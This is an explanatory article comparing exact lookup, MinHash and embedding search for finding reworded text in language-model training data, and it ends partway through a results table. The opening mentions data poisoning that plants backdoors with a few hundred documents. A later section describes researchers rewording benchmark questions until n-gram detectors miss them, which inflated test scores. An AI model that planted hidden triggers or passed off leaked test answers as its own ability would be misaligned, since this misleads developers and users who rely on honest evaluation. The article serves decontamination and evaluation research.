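# Finding reworded text in AI training data: near-duplicate matching and embedding search compared with exact lookup

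## Exact search of training data and why rewording defeats it

A large language model learns from a corpus, a collection of text that now usually runs to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Most of a modern corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots holding about a petabyte of text. The rest comes from code, scientific papers, books, forums and encyclopedias. Nobody can read that much, so anyone who wants to know whether a corpus contains a given text has to search for it.

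Often the text being searched for is a test question. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a model trained on those questions can score well from memory. Developers therefore try to remove test questions from the training data, a practice called decontamination, so that scores stay meaningful. Other people search because of privacy or copyright concerns, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Safety is another reason, for instance when a developer wants to check whether a model has really unlearned a harmful text. People may also search for text that was planted to corrupt a model. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, cites Anthropic's finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to give a large model a backdoor, a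 hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

Outsiders can search the real training data of very few models. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, divides models into fully open, open-weight and proprietary. Developers of fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, publish the training data along with everything else, while developers of open-weight models publish the finished model but not the data. For most other models, the nearest substitute is Common Crawl, assuming the developer used much of it.

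The standard tool is exact lookup, a search that returns only passages containing the query string itself. Recall is the share of true matches that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are true matches. Exact lookup scores perfectly on both if a true match has to contain the same string. But its recall can fall sharply if a true match only has to contain the same question or warning, because changing one word is enough to make the search miss a copy. Paraphrase blindness is a search's failure to find a known text after someone has reworded it.

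### How a suffix array finds a string

Reading trillions of tokens from end to end for every query would take far too long. Exact search engines do the slow work once, in advance, by sorting every position in the corpus according to the text that follows it. The result is a suffix array. Take the sentence "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran". It has nine words and so nine places to start reading. Sorted alphabetically, the nine readings come out like this:

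| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the dog ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat and the dog ran |
| 3 | 8 | dog ran |
| 4 | 2 | dog saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 7 | 4 | the cat and the dog ran |
| 8 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 9 | 1 | the dog saw the cat and the dog ran |

The middle column, read downwards, is the suffix array: 6, 5, 8, 2, 9, 3, 4, 7, 1. To find "the dog", the engine starts at row 5, the middle row. That row begins with "ran", which comes before "the dog" alphabetically, so the engine rules out rows 1 to 5. It then checks row 7, the middle of the remaining rows, which begins with "the cat" and is still too early. Rows 8 and 9 both begin with "the dog". Matches for a string are always next to each other, so the engine needs to find only the first and last matching rows. Here there are two matches,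 and the array gives their positions in the sentence, words 7 and 1.

This is binary search. Each look discards half of the remaining positions, so about 43 looks narrow five trillion positions down to one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) build the same array letter by letter for the word "banana". They report that search time scales with the length of the query times the logarithm of the length of the corpus. For a naive scan, it scales with the length of the query times the full length of the corpus.

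The table also shows why exact search misses reworded text. A search for "the hound ran" lands past row 9 and returns a count of zero. The phrase's only neighbour is "the dog saw", which has just the word "the" in common with it. Sorting groups texts by spelling, so it doesn't place "hound" near "dog".

### Infini-gram, infini-gram mini and OLMoTrace

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora totaling five trillion tokens. On RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion of those tokens, their engine counts the occurrences of a string of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. It can also retrieve the documents containing each match. For example, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation. The same service now covers the complete training data of several OLMo models.

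A suffix array takes up more space than the text it indexes, so *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that is common in bioinformatics. Its version stores one in every 32 entries of the array, plus a compressed and rearranged copy of the text, and computes the missing entries when a query comes in. The index is smaller than the corpus, but queries take seconds. Liu's dissertation later reported 83 terabytes of searchable text, including the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025.

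*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches in the other direction, starting from a model's response and looking for the longest stretches that occur word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. It finds them quickly by checking neighbours in the sorted list. Suppose the model writes "the dog barked". In the toy table that phrase would fall between rows 7 and 8, and row 8 begins with "the dog", so a single lookup shows that the longest match is two words. OLMoTrace does this from every position in the response and discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the stretches made of the least common words, roughly one for every twenty tokens of response, and shows up to ten source documents for each. An average response takes about four and a half seconds.

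Such a match is easy to overrate. The OLMoTrace paper cautions against treating the matched documents as a cause of the output or as evidence for it, and Barez and colleagues class the tool as retrieval rather than as a measure of what influenced the model. When Willison asked Olmo 3 for his own conference biography, one highlighted phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", matched a page about a different man. None of the documents he saw related to him, although every match was exact.

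### What a zero count proves

A count of zero proves only that the exact string does not occur in that index, and even that depends on how the engine matches text. Infini-gram splits each query into tokens and matches only at token boundaries, so a query for "a" counts the token "a" but not the letter inside other words. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, that engine accepts queries that end mid-word, but a misplaced capital letter prevents a match.

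Infini-gram can return zero matches even when matching text exists. It lets users join phrases with AND, so a search for "bleach AND ammonia" can find both words however the text between them is reworded, as long as they are within 100 tokens of each other by default. But when either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines only a random sample of 50,000 documents. According to its documentation, even an ordinary query like "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason.

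Long queries can also fail because a corpus may store one document in several pieces, and a string that crosses a break will not match. For this reason, *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched sentence by sentence when checking whether a particular dataset was in OLMo-2's training data, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

Careful researchers treat an exact search that finds nothing as only limited evidence that a model never saw the material. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which set models puzzles about invented languages, searched eight corpora for 19 strings from its prompts and answers. One string turned up, between one and four times in some of the corpora. The paper says that such checks cannot prove the models never saw the material, only make it much less likely that they did. That seems right, but it may overstate what the checks show about reworded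 text, because each string matches only one wording and the same rule can be written in countless ways.

### Five sentences about bleach

A household warning can stand in for the test question or the dangerous passage:

- **A:** "Never mix bleach with ammonia because the mixture releases toxic chloramine gas"
- **B:** "Never mix bleach with ammonia because the combination releases toxic chloramine gas"
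- **C:** "Combining household bleach and ammonia cleaners gives off a poisonous vapour"
- **D:** "She cleaned the bath with both bottles at once and was soon coughing too hard to stand"
- **E:** "Bleach and ammonia are both common ingredients in household cleaners"

If the searcher has A and the corpus contains the other four texts but not A, an exact lookup of A returns nothing. But searchers seldom require the whole text to match. They split it into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and count a document as a match if it shares at least one n-gram with the query.

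A has twelve words, and B differs only in the eighth, so the longest run they share is the first seven words, "Never mix bleach with ammonia because the". A contains five 8-grams, all of which include the eighth word, so an 8-gram search misses B. A also contains eight 5-grams. Three of these fall within the first seven words, and a 5-gram search can find B by matching any of them. Both searches miss C, which has "bleach" and "ammonia" in common with A but shares no two consecutive words with it.

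These lengths are close to those used in practice. OpenAI used runs of 13 words to check GPT-3 in 2020, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) still follows that rule. A strict 13-word rule could not be applied to A, which has only 12 words. Meta used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3, and OpenAI switched to 50-character strings for GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues also use 50-character strings, taking one from the start of each word of a test question. They call the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur in the corpus and "clean" if fewer than 20% do. All five of A's strings contain "mixture", so if the corpus contained only B, A would score zero and be labelled clean. By this measure, 27.7% of a sample from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam, was dirty in the web corpus DCLM-baseline. Xu and colleagues concede that they may have missed questions with small differences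 in the text, so the true figure could well be higher.

### The price of shorter n-grams

5-grams find matches that 8-grams miss, and even shorter n-grams would find more, but many of those matches would be in unrelated texts. For example, "because the" is a 2-gram of A that also appears in a large share of English writing.

Liu, Min and colleagues measured how much of the text immediately before each position in fresh documents already occurred somewhere in an index of 360 billion tokens. They had first removed documents from the index that overlapped heavily with the fresh ones. The median match was six tokens long, and more than 90% of positions had a match of at least four. A shared run of four or five tokens is therefore very weak evidence of copying, and chance matches will be longer in a corpus of several trillion tokens.

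Long runs also produce false matches, but fewer. Xu and colleagues checked their dirty questions with an LLM judge, a language model asked whether two texts really match, and it rejected 1% to 3% of them, depending on the corpus. One rejected question, "Where do you buy vegetables?", had matched unrelated dialogue. *The Lexical Imprint* reports that 13-gram matching flagged fewer than 0.3% of the items in each of nine benchmarks out of twelve. The other three had more matches because they quote encyclopedia-like passages that are also on the web, but no answers were leaked.

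Developers respond by requiring stronger matches for short texts, as *Olmo 3* (2025) does. In *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a project on machine-checked mathematical proofs, a token-level match counts automatically only if the theorem's statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, and a person reviews approximate matches. *Hubble* (2025), which plants texts in training data to study memorisation, first had to remove copies that were already there. It required texts of up to 40 tokens to match in full, and longer texts to match in a run half their length. All of these rules protect precision, but they also make reworded copies easier to miss.

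A model can still learn a text from altered copies that exact search misses. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce word for word when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. The researchers traced a few of these at random and found slightly altered copies in the training data every time. Deleting any stretch of text that shared even a 5-gram with a passage cut the rate to about 1%, and the passages the models could still complete tended to be predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. This is strong evidence that altered copies help models learn a text, at least for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The 5-gram filter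 worked because the altered copies still shared short runs of words with the originals, as B does with A.

Exact search can miss reworded or translated text because it looks for matching word sequences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a 13-gram check and found that 175 of the 450 items in its logic test overlapped with the training pool. The paper names paraphrase as the method's known blind spot and says it matters most for translated tests. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, notes that a translated test question can evade overlap checks and still inflate scores.

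### Four ways of being related to a text

The usual measure of overlap in wording is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams two texts share divided by the number found in either. A and B have eleven words in common out of thirteen, which gives 0.85. The table compares each sentence with A, ignoring capitals:

| Sentence | Relation to A | Longest shared run | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, two-word runs |
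|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | near-duplicate | 7 words | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| C | semantic duplicate | 1 word | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | same hazard in another form | 1 word | 0.07 | 0 |
| E | same topic only | 1 word | 0.10 | 0 |

A near-duplicate is a copy with small edits that still shares much of its wording with the original. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words. C counts as a semantic duplicate for most purposes, but not for someone who needs to know whether a corpus names the gas. D is harder to classify because it describes the accident that A warns against without naming a chemical. A reader would need the label on the bottles, or some experience of cleaning bathrooms, to draw the lesson. E mentions both chemicals but no danger.

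Comparing each text's wording with A's picks out B but doesn't separate the other texts by meaning. On single words, E is slightly closer to A than C is, with 2 shared words in 20 against 2 in 21. The result is worse when the search starts from C, because C and E both contain "bleach and ammonia". A 3-gram search for the warning in C therefore returns the harmless E and misses A and B.

Researchers have proposed two remedies. The first combines MinHash, which reduces each text to a short numerical signature for estimating Jaccard similarity, with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts the signatures into buckets so that only likely matches need comparing. Together they can find B in a huge corpus, but they miss C because its Jaccard similarity to A is zero. The second remedy is dense retrieval, which uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a neural network, that places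 texts of similar meaning near each other. Dense retrieval returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Searching with A as the query could find C, but it could also return E, which is about the same two chemicals, and might still miss D.

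## Reprinted news stories: MinHash compared with a trained text encoder

Andrei Broder set out the idea behind MinHash in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), when the problem was duplicate web pages. He and his colleagues could not compare every pair of the more than 30 million documents collected by the AltaVista search engine, so they compared a small random sample of each document's wording. They grouped documents that shared about half their wording or more, and 12.3 million ended up in a group with at least one other. Developers still clean training corpora this way, and *SEDD* (2025) calls MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing the de facto standard.

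### Why two minima agree as often as two texts overlap

MinHash starts by cutting each text into n-grams, here runs of five words. Sentences A and B, the two bleach warnings that differ in one word, have eight 5-grams each and share three. Together they contain 13 different 5-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/13, or 0.23.

A hash function then turns each 5-gram into a number. The same 5-gram always gets the same number, but otherwise the numbers look random. For each sentence, the program keeps only the smallest of the eight numbers.

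The hash function in effect shuffles the thirteen 5-grams, and the one with the smallest number comes first. Three of the 5-grams appear in both sentences, five only in A and five only in B. If one of the three shared 5-grams comes first, it is the minimum for both sentences, so the minima agree. If one of the other ten comes first, it is the minimum for one sentence, and the other sentence must have a different minimum because it doesn't contain that 5-gram. If every order is equally likely, the minima therefore agree with probability 3/13. By the same reasoning, the probability of agreement for any two texts is their Jaccard similarity, J.

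One shuffle gives only a yes or a no, so MinHash repeats the step with many hash functions and keeps the minimum from each. This list of minima is the text's signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J. With 112 hash functions, the signatures of A and B should agree in about 26 places, give or take four or five. Broder drew his sample a little differently, keeping a fixed number of the smallest values from a single shuffle, but the same argument applies. He thought 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. A book's signature is no longer than a page's, and *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, a companion paper, gives the size as a few hundred bytes.

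### How bands turn signatures into matches

Even with short signatures, there are too many pairs of documents to compare. *Olmo 3* reports that 12.7 billion documents were left to check for near-duplicates after exact copies were deleted, which form about 80 billion billion pairs. LSH skips almost all of them. It cuts each signature into b bands of r values, and two documents become a candidate pair only if all r values agree in at least one band.

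One MinHash value agrees between two documents with probability J, so all r values in a band agree with probability J^r. The band fails to agree with probability 1 − J^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The chance that at least one band agrees is therefore 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents an open web corpus, gives its settings as 5-grams, 112 hash functions and 14 bands of 8. Any pair that agrees in one band counts as a match. At J = 0.75 a single band agrees about one time in ten, and 14 bands together give a 77% chance. At the 0.23 of sentences A and B, a single band agrees about eight times in a million, and the overall chance is roughly 1 in 9,000. For *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), developers used 450 bands of 20, which takes 9,000 hashes per document and makes the cut-off sharper:

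| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (A and B) | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.85 | 99% | over 99.9% |

B is a near-duplicate of A, but either setting would find it only by luck because the text is so short. Changing one word in A replaces five of its eight 5-grams. The same change in the middle of a thousand-word page replaces five of 996 and leaves J at 0.99, so MinHash would almost certainly pair the two versions of the page.

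The choice of n-gram matters as much as the bands do. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 14 bands of 8, but on runs of five characters. A and B share 64 of their 90 different character runs, so J rises to 0.71 and the chance of agreeing in some band to about 61%. The researchers then kept only pairs with an estimated similarity above 0.8, a test that A and B would usually fail. Sentence C, which gives the warning in other words, has a J of only 0.07 even on characters.

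### A short passage in a long page

MinHash can also miss an exact copy inside a longer text. Suppose a 1,000-word web page quotes sentence A in full. The page has 996 5-grams, including all eight of A's, so J is 8/996, or about 0.008. LSH would almost never pair the sentence with the page, though exact lookup would find the copy immediately.

Broder had a second measure for this case, called containment, which is the number of n-grams the two texts share divided by the number in the text being looked for. A's containment in the page is 8/8, or 1. If the page quoted B instead, A's containment would be 3/8.

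Containment is harder to estimate than J, because the sample has to grow with the document. As a compromise, Broder suggested sampling a smaller fraction of longer documents. Under his rule, a comparison with a page of this length would use about one 5-gram in eight. On average, that would keep one of A's 5-grams, but about a third of the time it would keep none. Broder warned that the estimate is error-prone for very short texts inside much longer ones.

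Partial copies survive MinHash in practice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918. Its developers removed 418 documents with MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, then held back a sample of 2,944 documents from training. In 180 of these, about 6%, at least half the content was also in the training text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that altered copies are everywhere in real training data and that deduplication leaves them in place.

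### Searching for passages instead of documents

In *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, Peng, Wang and Deng (2023) avoided the problem by giving every passage in the corpus its own signature. The number of passages makes this difficult. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 452,676 passages of at least 50 tokens, counting every possible start and end.

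Neighbouring passages usually have the same minimum hash value, so one index entry can cover many of them. Suppose token 400 has the smallest hash value in a 1,000-token text. Every passage that includes token 400 has that value as its minimum, so a single entry covers them all. The remaining passages lie entirely to the left or right of token 400. The program repeats the step on each side and stops when a piece is shorter than the minimum passage length, here 50 tokens. For a text of n different tokens and a minimum passage length of t, the expected number of entries for each hash function is 2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1, or about 38 for the 1,000-token text.

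To answer a query, the program computes the query's minima, looks them up, and returns the passages that share enough of them. Peng and colleagues hashed single tokens rather than 5-grams, so word order had no effect and changing a word lowered the similarity less. A and B have a similarity of 0.85 when compared by single words.

Peng and colleagues tried the method on text that small language models had written, cut into pieces of 32 tokens. For one model, 2.3% of the pieces had a match in its training corpus at an estimated similarity of 1, and 4.8% had one at 0.8 or above. The looser threshold roughly doubled the share of pieces with a match, but some of the added matches may be boilerplate, since the paper's examples are a software licence and the heading of a court opinion. The method also needs a minimum length because very short matches are mostly noise. They set it at 25 tokens or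 more, which would probably rule out a twelve-word warning.

*Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of search so that informative words can count for more. The paper compares "I read about Einstein in a book" with "I studied Einstein through a book" and "I roamed about in a castle". Each of the other two sentences shares four words out of nine with the first, so ordinary Jaccard similarity gives both pairs the same score. When common words count for almost nothing, the Einstein pair scores about 0.5 and the other pair nearly zero. This weighting would help little with the bleach sentences, because the reworded warning C and the harmless E share the same two words with A, "bleach" and "ammonia", and extra weight on those words raises both scores.

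*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, July 2026) also uses word order. The tool samples four-word runs from each text, chosen so that any two texts that share nine words in a row have at least one sampled run in common. It then looks for chains of at least five matches in the same order and at nearly the same spacing in both texts. A and B share only seven words in a row, too few for a chain.

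Olsen and colleagues tested the tool on pairs of texts. In the true matches, one text contained about half a page of the other, with small formatting changes and unrelated text added. For the false matches, they shuffled a document, paraphrased parts of it with a language model and added boilerplate, until no shared stretch was longer than a sentence or two. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random true match above a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On Wikipedia articles, the chains scored 0.998 and dense retrieval with a recent embedding model 0.000.

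That zero means that dense retrieval ranked practically every altered document above every real copy. This counts as a failure because Olsen and colleagues were looking for copyrighted text, and copyright protects wording rather than ideas. Someone looking for reworded text would want many of the documents counted as false matches in this test. Still, the result counts against embedding whole documents. The unrelated text around the real copies probably made their embeddings less similar to the source's, much as the rest of a long page outweighs sentence A under MinHash.

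### Wire stories with known duplicates

Olsen and colleagues generated their test pairs with a program. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) instead used duplicates that newspaper editors had made. It is still the most careful comparison of MinHash with a trained encoder, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding.

Measuring recall in a large corpus is usually impossible, because nobody can find all the copies of a text by hand. Old newspapers are an exception. American local papers took more than half their content from wire services and syndicates, so a story from the Associated Press could run in many towns on the same day, with each paper cutting it to fit. Because news goes out of date quickly, a team that reads every front page from a single day can find nearly all the copies of that day's stories.

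The resulting dataset, NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 articles from 973 newspapers, dated 1920 to 1977, with 122,876 pairs of duplicates. A program first grouped articles whose wording overlapped even slightly. Research assistants then split the groups that were wrong, merged others and checked every article left over. When two people labelled the same pairs, they agreed on 98.1% of them. The test set covers two days in 1930 and one in 1974, and a day in 1955 was used for tuning.

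NEWS-COPY counts two articles as duplicates if they came from the same original article, however much an editor cut it. Two reporters' accounts of the same event are not duplicates, nor are a story and a later update that adds news. NEWS-COPY therefore tests for near-duplicates, including badly damaged ones, and many semantic duplicates count as wrong answers.

The true duplicates had a mean Jaccard similarity of only 23% on 5-grams, the same as A and B, and FineWeb's settings would almost always miss a pair at that level. Exact lookup of ten-word runs could find more of them, since only 19% of the pairs had no such run in common. 31% had no 15-word run in common, so the 13-word rule that OpenAI used for GPT-3 would miss between 19% and 31% of the pairs.

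### Four methods and their scores

Silcock and colleagues compared two ways of measuring shared wording with two neural methods:

- **N-gram overlap** computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of articles in full, on runs of three words.
- **LSH** estimates the same thing from MinHash signatures with ten hash functions.
- **The encoder** turns the start of each article, up to 512 tokens, into an embedding and links articles whose embeddings are close. Silcock and colleagues trained it on labelled pairs from NEWS-COPY, moving duplicates closer together and other articles further apart.
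- **Re-ranking** starts with the encoder and passes each article's nearest neighbours to a second network, which reads both articles of a pair together. This is more accurate but far too slow to run on every pair.

Each method sorted the articles into groups of duplicates. The score is the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how often the method and the human labels agree, across all pairs of articles, on whether the two belong in the same group. It is corrected for chance, so random grouping scores about 0 and perfect grouping scores 100. The correction matters because the test set has about 55,000 duplicate pairs and 100.9 million other pairs. A method that found no duplicates would classify about 99.9% of pairs correctly, but its Adjusted Rand Index would be 0.

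| Method | Whole test set | 1930 only | 1974 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| N-gram overlap | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Encoder with re-ranking | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The gap arose mainly because the duplicates didn't share enough wording. The crude signature produced by ten hash functions explains little of it, since full n-gram overlap, which involves no estimation, scored only 1.3 points higher than LSH.

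Much of the overlap was missing because software had misread the text in old page images. In the worst articles, it got hardly any words right. The 1974 pages were cleaner, and on them the encoder's lead over LSH fell from 28 points to 10. Automatic spelling correction raised n-gram overlap from 75.0 to 81.1 on the whole test set. Most web text was never scanned, so the encoder's 10-point lead on the 1974 pages is the better guide to a modern corpus.

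### What the encoder learned from its training

The encoder's lead also comes from training on the same kind of text. Silcock and colleagues started from S-BERT, a general-purpose encoder trained to judge similarity of meaning. Without the extra training, it scored 70.0, below both methods that count shared wording.

Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *RETSim* and got a similar result. Two other general-purpose encoders scored 73.0 and 74.2, while better-tuned MinHash reached 78.3. Their own small encoder, trained on web text with artificial typos and edits, scored 83.1 when it compared articles in chunks of 512 characters, but 70.4 when it averaged the chunks into one embedding per article. Many of the duplicates in NEWS-COPY are much longer than their partners, so averaging over the whole article obscures the part that matches. To outperform MinHash at finding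 near-duplicates, embeddings therefore have to come from a model trained to ignore the right differences and cover pieces of text of about the right size.

The encoder's training on old newspapers carried over to other text. Silcock and colleagues applied the encoder unchanged to RealNews, a set of about 13 million online news articles from a common training corpus, where the noise comes from websites that lightly edit other people's stories. The encoder placed 902,019 articles in groups of duplicates. MinHash with the NEWS-COPY settings produced 40 times as many duplicate pairs, many of them false. With stricter settings (10-grams and a threshold of 0.8), MinHash placed only 81,994 articles in groups. Among sampled groups that only one method found, 20% of the encoder's and 44% of MinHash's were false. Nobody knows how many duplicates both methods missed, because RealNews is not fully labelled.

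The two methods differed most clearly on test questions. ReCoRD is a reading test made from news articles. The encoder found 519 ReCoRD texts in RealNews, and 3% of a checked sample were false matches. Strict MinHash found two, so a developer who relied on it to decontaminate RealNews would have left nearly all of that material in.

Loosening MinHash to catch more reprints can also make it match different stories. For a run on 10 million newspaper articles, Silcock and colleagues used 15 bands of 2 hashes, which gives a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.23 a 56% chance of matching and a pair at 0.10 a 14% chance. MinHash found 486,460 reprinted stories, which appeared 11.6 times each on average, while the encoder found 810,080, which appeared 6.4 times each. The average in the hand-labelled data was 6.3, so the loose MinHash setting probably grouped different stories together and still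 missed many real reprints.

### Two reports of the same fire

NEWS-COPY provides less evidence about deliberate rewording, because its copies differ where editors shortened stories or scanners garbled the text. The encoder's mistakes are the best clue to how it would handle deliberate rewording.

Silcock and colleagues examined 50 pairs that the encoder had marked as duplicates but the labels had not. Two were labelling errors. The other 48 were separate articles about the same story, such as two reports of a 1930 house fire in Frederick, Colorado, that killed seven people. One report places the town southwest of Greeley and the other describes a two-room shack near a mine, but both describe a miner who died trying to rescue the family. In a search for reworded text, many of these pairs would count as correct matches. This suggests that the encoder can recognise some semantic duplicates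 even though it was trained to reject them. Its recall on such pairs is unknown because nobody labelled them all. The paper's examples also share many names and phrases, which makes them easier to match than A and C.

Most of the duplicates that the encoder missed were damaged. Of 50 missed pairs, 16 included a very badly scanned article and 24 had lost their opening paragraphs or another large part of the text. *Pair-Level Essay-Scale Republication and Reuse from Fragmented Historical Text Reuse* (2026), which follows eighteenth-century essays between books and newspapers, suggests that real reuse can be even messier. Its genuine cases include reordered paragraphs and local rewriting as well as cuts.

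Historians of newspapers have partly switched to encoders, according to a review of the field in *Southern Newswires* (2025). Developers of language models have mostly kept MinHash and added checks around it. Olmo 3's developers first removed exact copies, which eliminated 66% of the documents. They then used MinHash, confirming each match with a full Jaccard calculation, to remove 24% of what remained, and a suffix array to pick out repeated boilerplate. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses MinHash as a first filter because it takes little compute, then confirms the candidates by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. These checks improve precision, but they cannot recover reworded copies that MinHash missed.

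A few projects also run an embedding search. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify factual claims, removed near-duplicate claims with MinHash at a threshold of 0.7 and reported that paraphrased pairs got through. It therefore compared the claims' embeddings too, and dropped a claim from the training set if its cosine similarity to an earlier one was 0.70 or more. To keep test claims out of the training data, it used a threshold of 0.90.

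## Rephrased exam questions: embedding search and the choice of threshold

Cosine similarity is a matter of degree, so an embedding search needs a threshold to decide what counts as a match, as DecomposeRL's did. Rephrased exam questions are a good test of whether a single threshold can work, because they keep the meaning of the original but almost none of its wording, and the person who rephrased them knows which original each one came from.

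### From passages to vectors

Dense retrieval was developed for question answering, where a question and the passage that answers it often use different words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, which a passage about the "villain" Sauron can answer. They cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder turned every passage into a vector of 768 numbers, a slow step that had to be done only once, and they stored the vectors in an index. For each question, a second encoder produced a vector, and the index returned the k passages with the closest vectors, where k was typically 20 to 100.

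The encoders have to learn which texts belong together. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on pairs made up of a question and a passage that answers it, 128 pairs at a time. For each question, the right passage competes with the 127 passages that answer the other questions, and with a passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer. Training adjusts the encoders to reduce this quantity:

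loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

Here q is the question, p⁺ is the right passage, the sum runs over the wrong passages p⁻, and sim is the similarity of two vectors. The loss is near zero only when the right passage scores well above all the wrong ones. What counts as "close" therefore depends on which texts were paired as related in training. An encoder trained on questions and answers learns to put a question near its answer, which is more useful for a search engine than for someone looking for copies of the question.

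On real Google queries, embedding search returned a passage with the answer in its top 20 results 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset whose question writers could see the passage and reused its words.

Encoders have grown much larger since then. For *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a general language model and used a larger one to generate about 150 million training pairs. Several recent decontamination tests use the smallest version, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which represents each text as 1,024 numbers.

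### Cosine similarity in two dimensions

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| × |v|)

where d is the number of entries in each vector and |u| is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d². Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose the query's vector is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the index holds four passages. (The numbers are invented and stand for no particular text.)

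| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 6) | (32 + 18) / (5 × 10) | 1.00 |
| Q | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| R | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.80 |
| S | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |

P's vector is twice as long as the query's but points in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. A search for the top two passages returns P and Q. A threshold of 0.75 also returns R, and a threshold of 0.97 returns only P. A top-k search always returns k passages, even if the corpus contains nothing relevant, while a threshold search can return none or millions.

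### Models trained on rephrased tests

Yang, Chiang and colleagues published *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* in November 2023, when most developers still used n-gram matching to decontaminate training data. They had a strong language model rewrite test questions, checked each result with a detector such as n-gram overlap, and asked for another version if the detector flagged it. One school maths problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". In the new version the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and the two full problems share at most four consecutive words.

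They then trained models on the rephrased questions, making 16 passes over the set for MMLU. Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 45.3% to 88.5% on the original MMLU questions when only the question had been reworded, and to 82.0% when the answer options had been reworded too. The 13B version rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, the set of school maths problems that includes Janet's ducks. On HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python exercises, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4.

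So a model can learn a test from reworded copies, and it matters if a search misses them. The experiment gives little evidence of how much they matter in practice, because the models made sixteen passes over nothing but test questions, while a reworded question may turn up once among trillions of tokens in a real corpus. Part of the gain could also come from the test format, since the original models saw five worked examples before each MMLU and GSM-8K question and the trained ones saw none.

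### Two hundred pairs per subject

To compare ways of finding the copies, Yang and colleagues took three MMLU subjects and built 200 pairs of questions for each. In 100 pairs, one question was a rewording of the other. The other 100 were random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if both are perfect and 0 if the method finds no true match. A method that makes no false matches but finds only half of the true ones scores 0.67. Random guessing scored 0.5 here. These are the scores on questions reworded in English, with a cosine threshold of 0.5 for both encoders:

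| Method | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
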